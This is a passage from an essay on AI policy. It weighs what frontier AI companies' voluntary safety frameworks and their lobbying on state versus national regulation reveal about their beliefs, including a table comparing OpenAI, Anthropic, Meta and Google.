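What the companies do matters more for premise 2, that safety frameworks slow developers down. Outsiders cannot see the companies' schedules, so much of the public case for this premise rests on the companies' own statements. If a company warns that restraint would be ruinous but keeps its own framework, it probably doesn't think the framework slows it down much.

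A company may find that its framework is worth more to it, in safety, reputation and customers' trust, than it costs in money and time. The company can consistently keep the framework and oppose a law requiring the same precautions if the law would cost it more than those benefits are worth. It then has to explain why the law would cost so much more than taking the same precautions voluntarily.

A company may prefer its own framework to a law for several reasons. Different states might make conflicting demands, and a law brings fines and lawsuits. A company can also rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, but it cannot rewrite a law. That is a reasonable concern if the rules turn out to be badly designed, as Amodei feared. But a framework may be less of a burden partly because the company can abandon the most burdensome parts.

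A company might also keep a framework mainly to persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. The framework would then show little about what the company believes, and outsiders would have to look at what the company did when complying with a threshold would set it back. OpenAI's decision to hold up work on Astra is the best evidence that at least one framework is meant to do more than persuade lawmakers.

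### One national standard

OpenAI, Google and the American Edge Project all said they opposed state laws because differing state rules would slow American companies, and that the federal government should set a single standard. The concern is reasonable, since fifty versions of a testing requirement would waste time without making anyone safer.

The best test of whether a company only wants to avoid conflicting rules is whether it supports a single binding national rule. A company that wants no legal obligation can be expected to reject one.

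| | State rules on frontier models | National rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; wanted federal law to override state rules in 2025 | Voluntary testing in 2025, mandatory rules in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable to the amended SB 1047; backed three later state laws | A transparency standard in 2025, mandatory testing in 2026 |
| Meta | Criticised SB 1047; funds a group that campaigns against separate state laws | Opposes an industry-wide slowdown |
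| Google | Criticised SB 1047; wanted federal law to override state rules in 2025 | A national framework with voluntary testing in 2025 |

The explanation fits OpenAI's position in September 2026 but not its position in March 2025, when it wanted to replace state rules with a voluntary programme. It partly fits OpenAI's 2024 letter. OpenAI supported Biden's executive order, which included reporting duties. But the three bills it endorsed in Congress, as it described them, dealt with the AI Safety Institute, research resources and education, and none would have required developers to test their models.

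Google's record only partly fits the explanation. To avoid duplicate testing, it proposed that a developer's home government assess a model and other countries accept the result. But it wanted the American tests to be voluntary, so its plan would have removed state duties without creating a federal duty to test.

Meta's record fits the argument worst, because Zuckerberg argues that companies' own incentives are enough, which would count against a national standard as well as fifty state ones. He also spoke to Trump shortly before Trump called off the May 2026 signing of the order on voluntary testing.

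Anthropic supported a national standard but accepted three separate state laws without waiting for one. This suggests that a large developer can bear the burden of a few state rules, at least when they mostly require disclosure.

By September 2026, senators were considering proposals to require frontier developers to submit their systems to government-backed testing and to let courts block a release in the most serious cases. The Indian Express reports that fear of China makes almost any such law harder to pass. How OpenAI, Google and Meta lobby on these proposals will be better evidence of what they want than their 2025 submissions, because the proposals make a single binding standard a real possibility.
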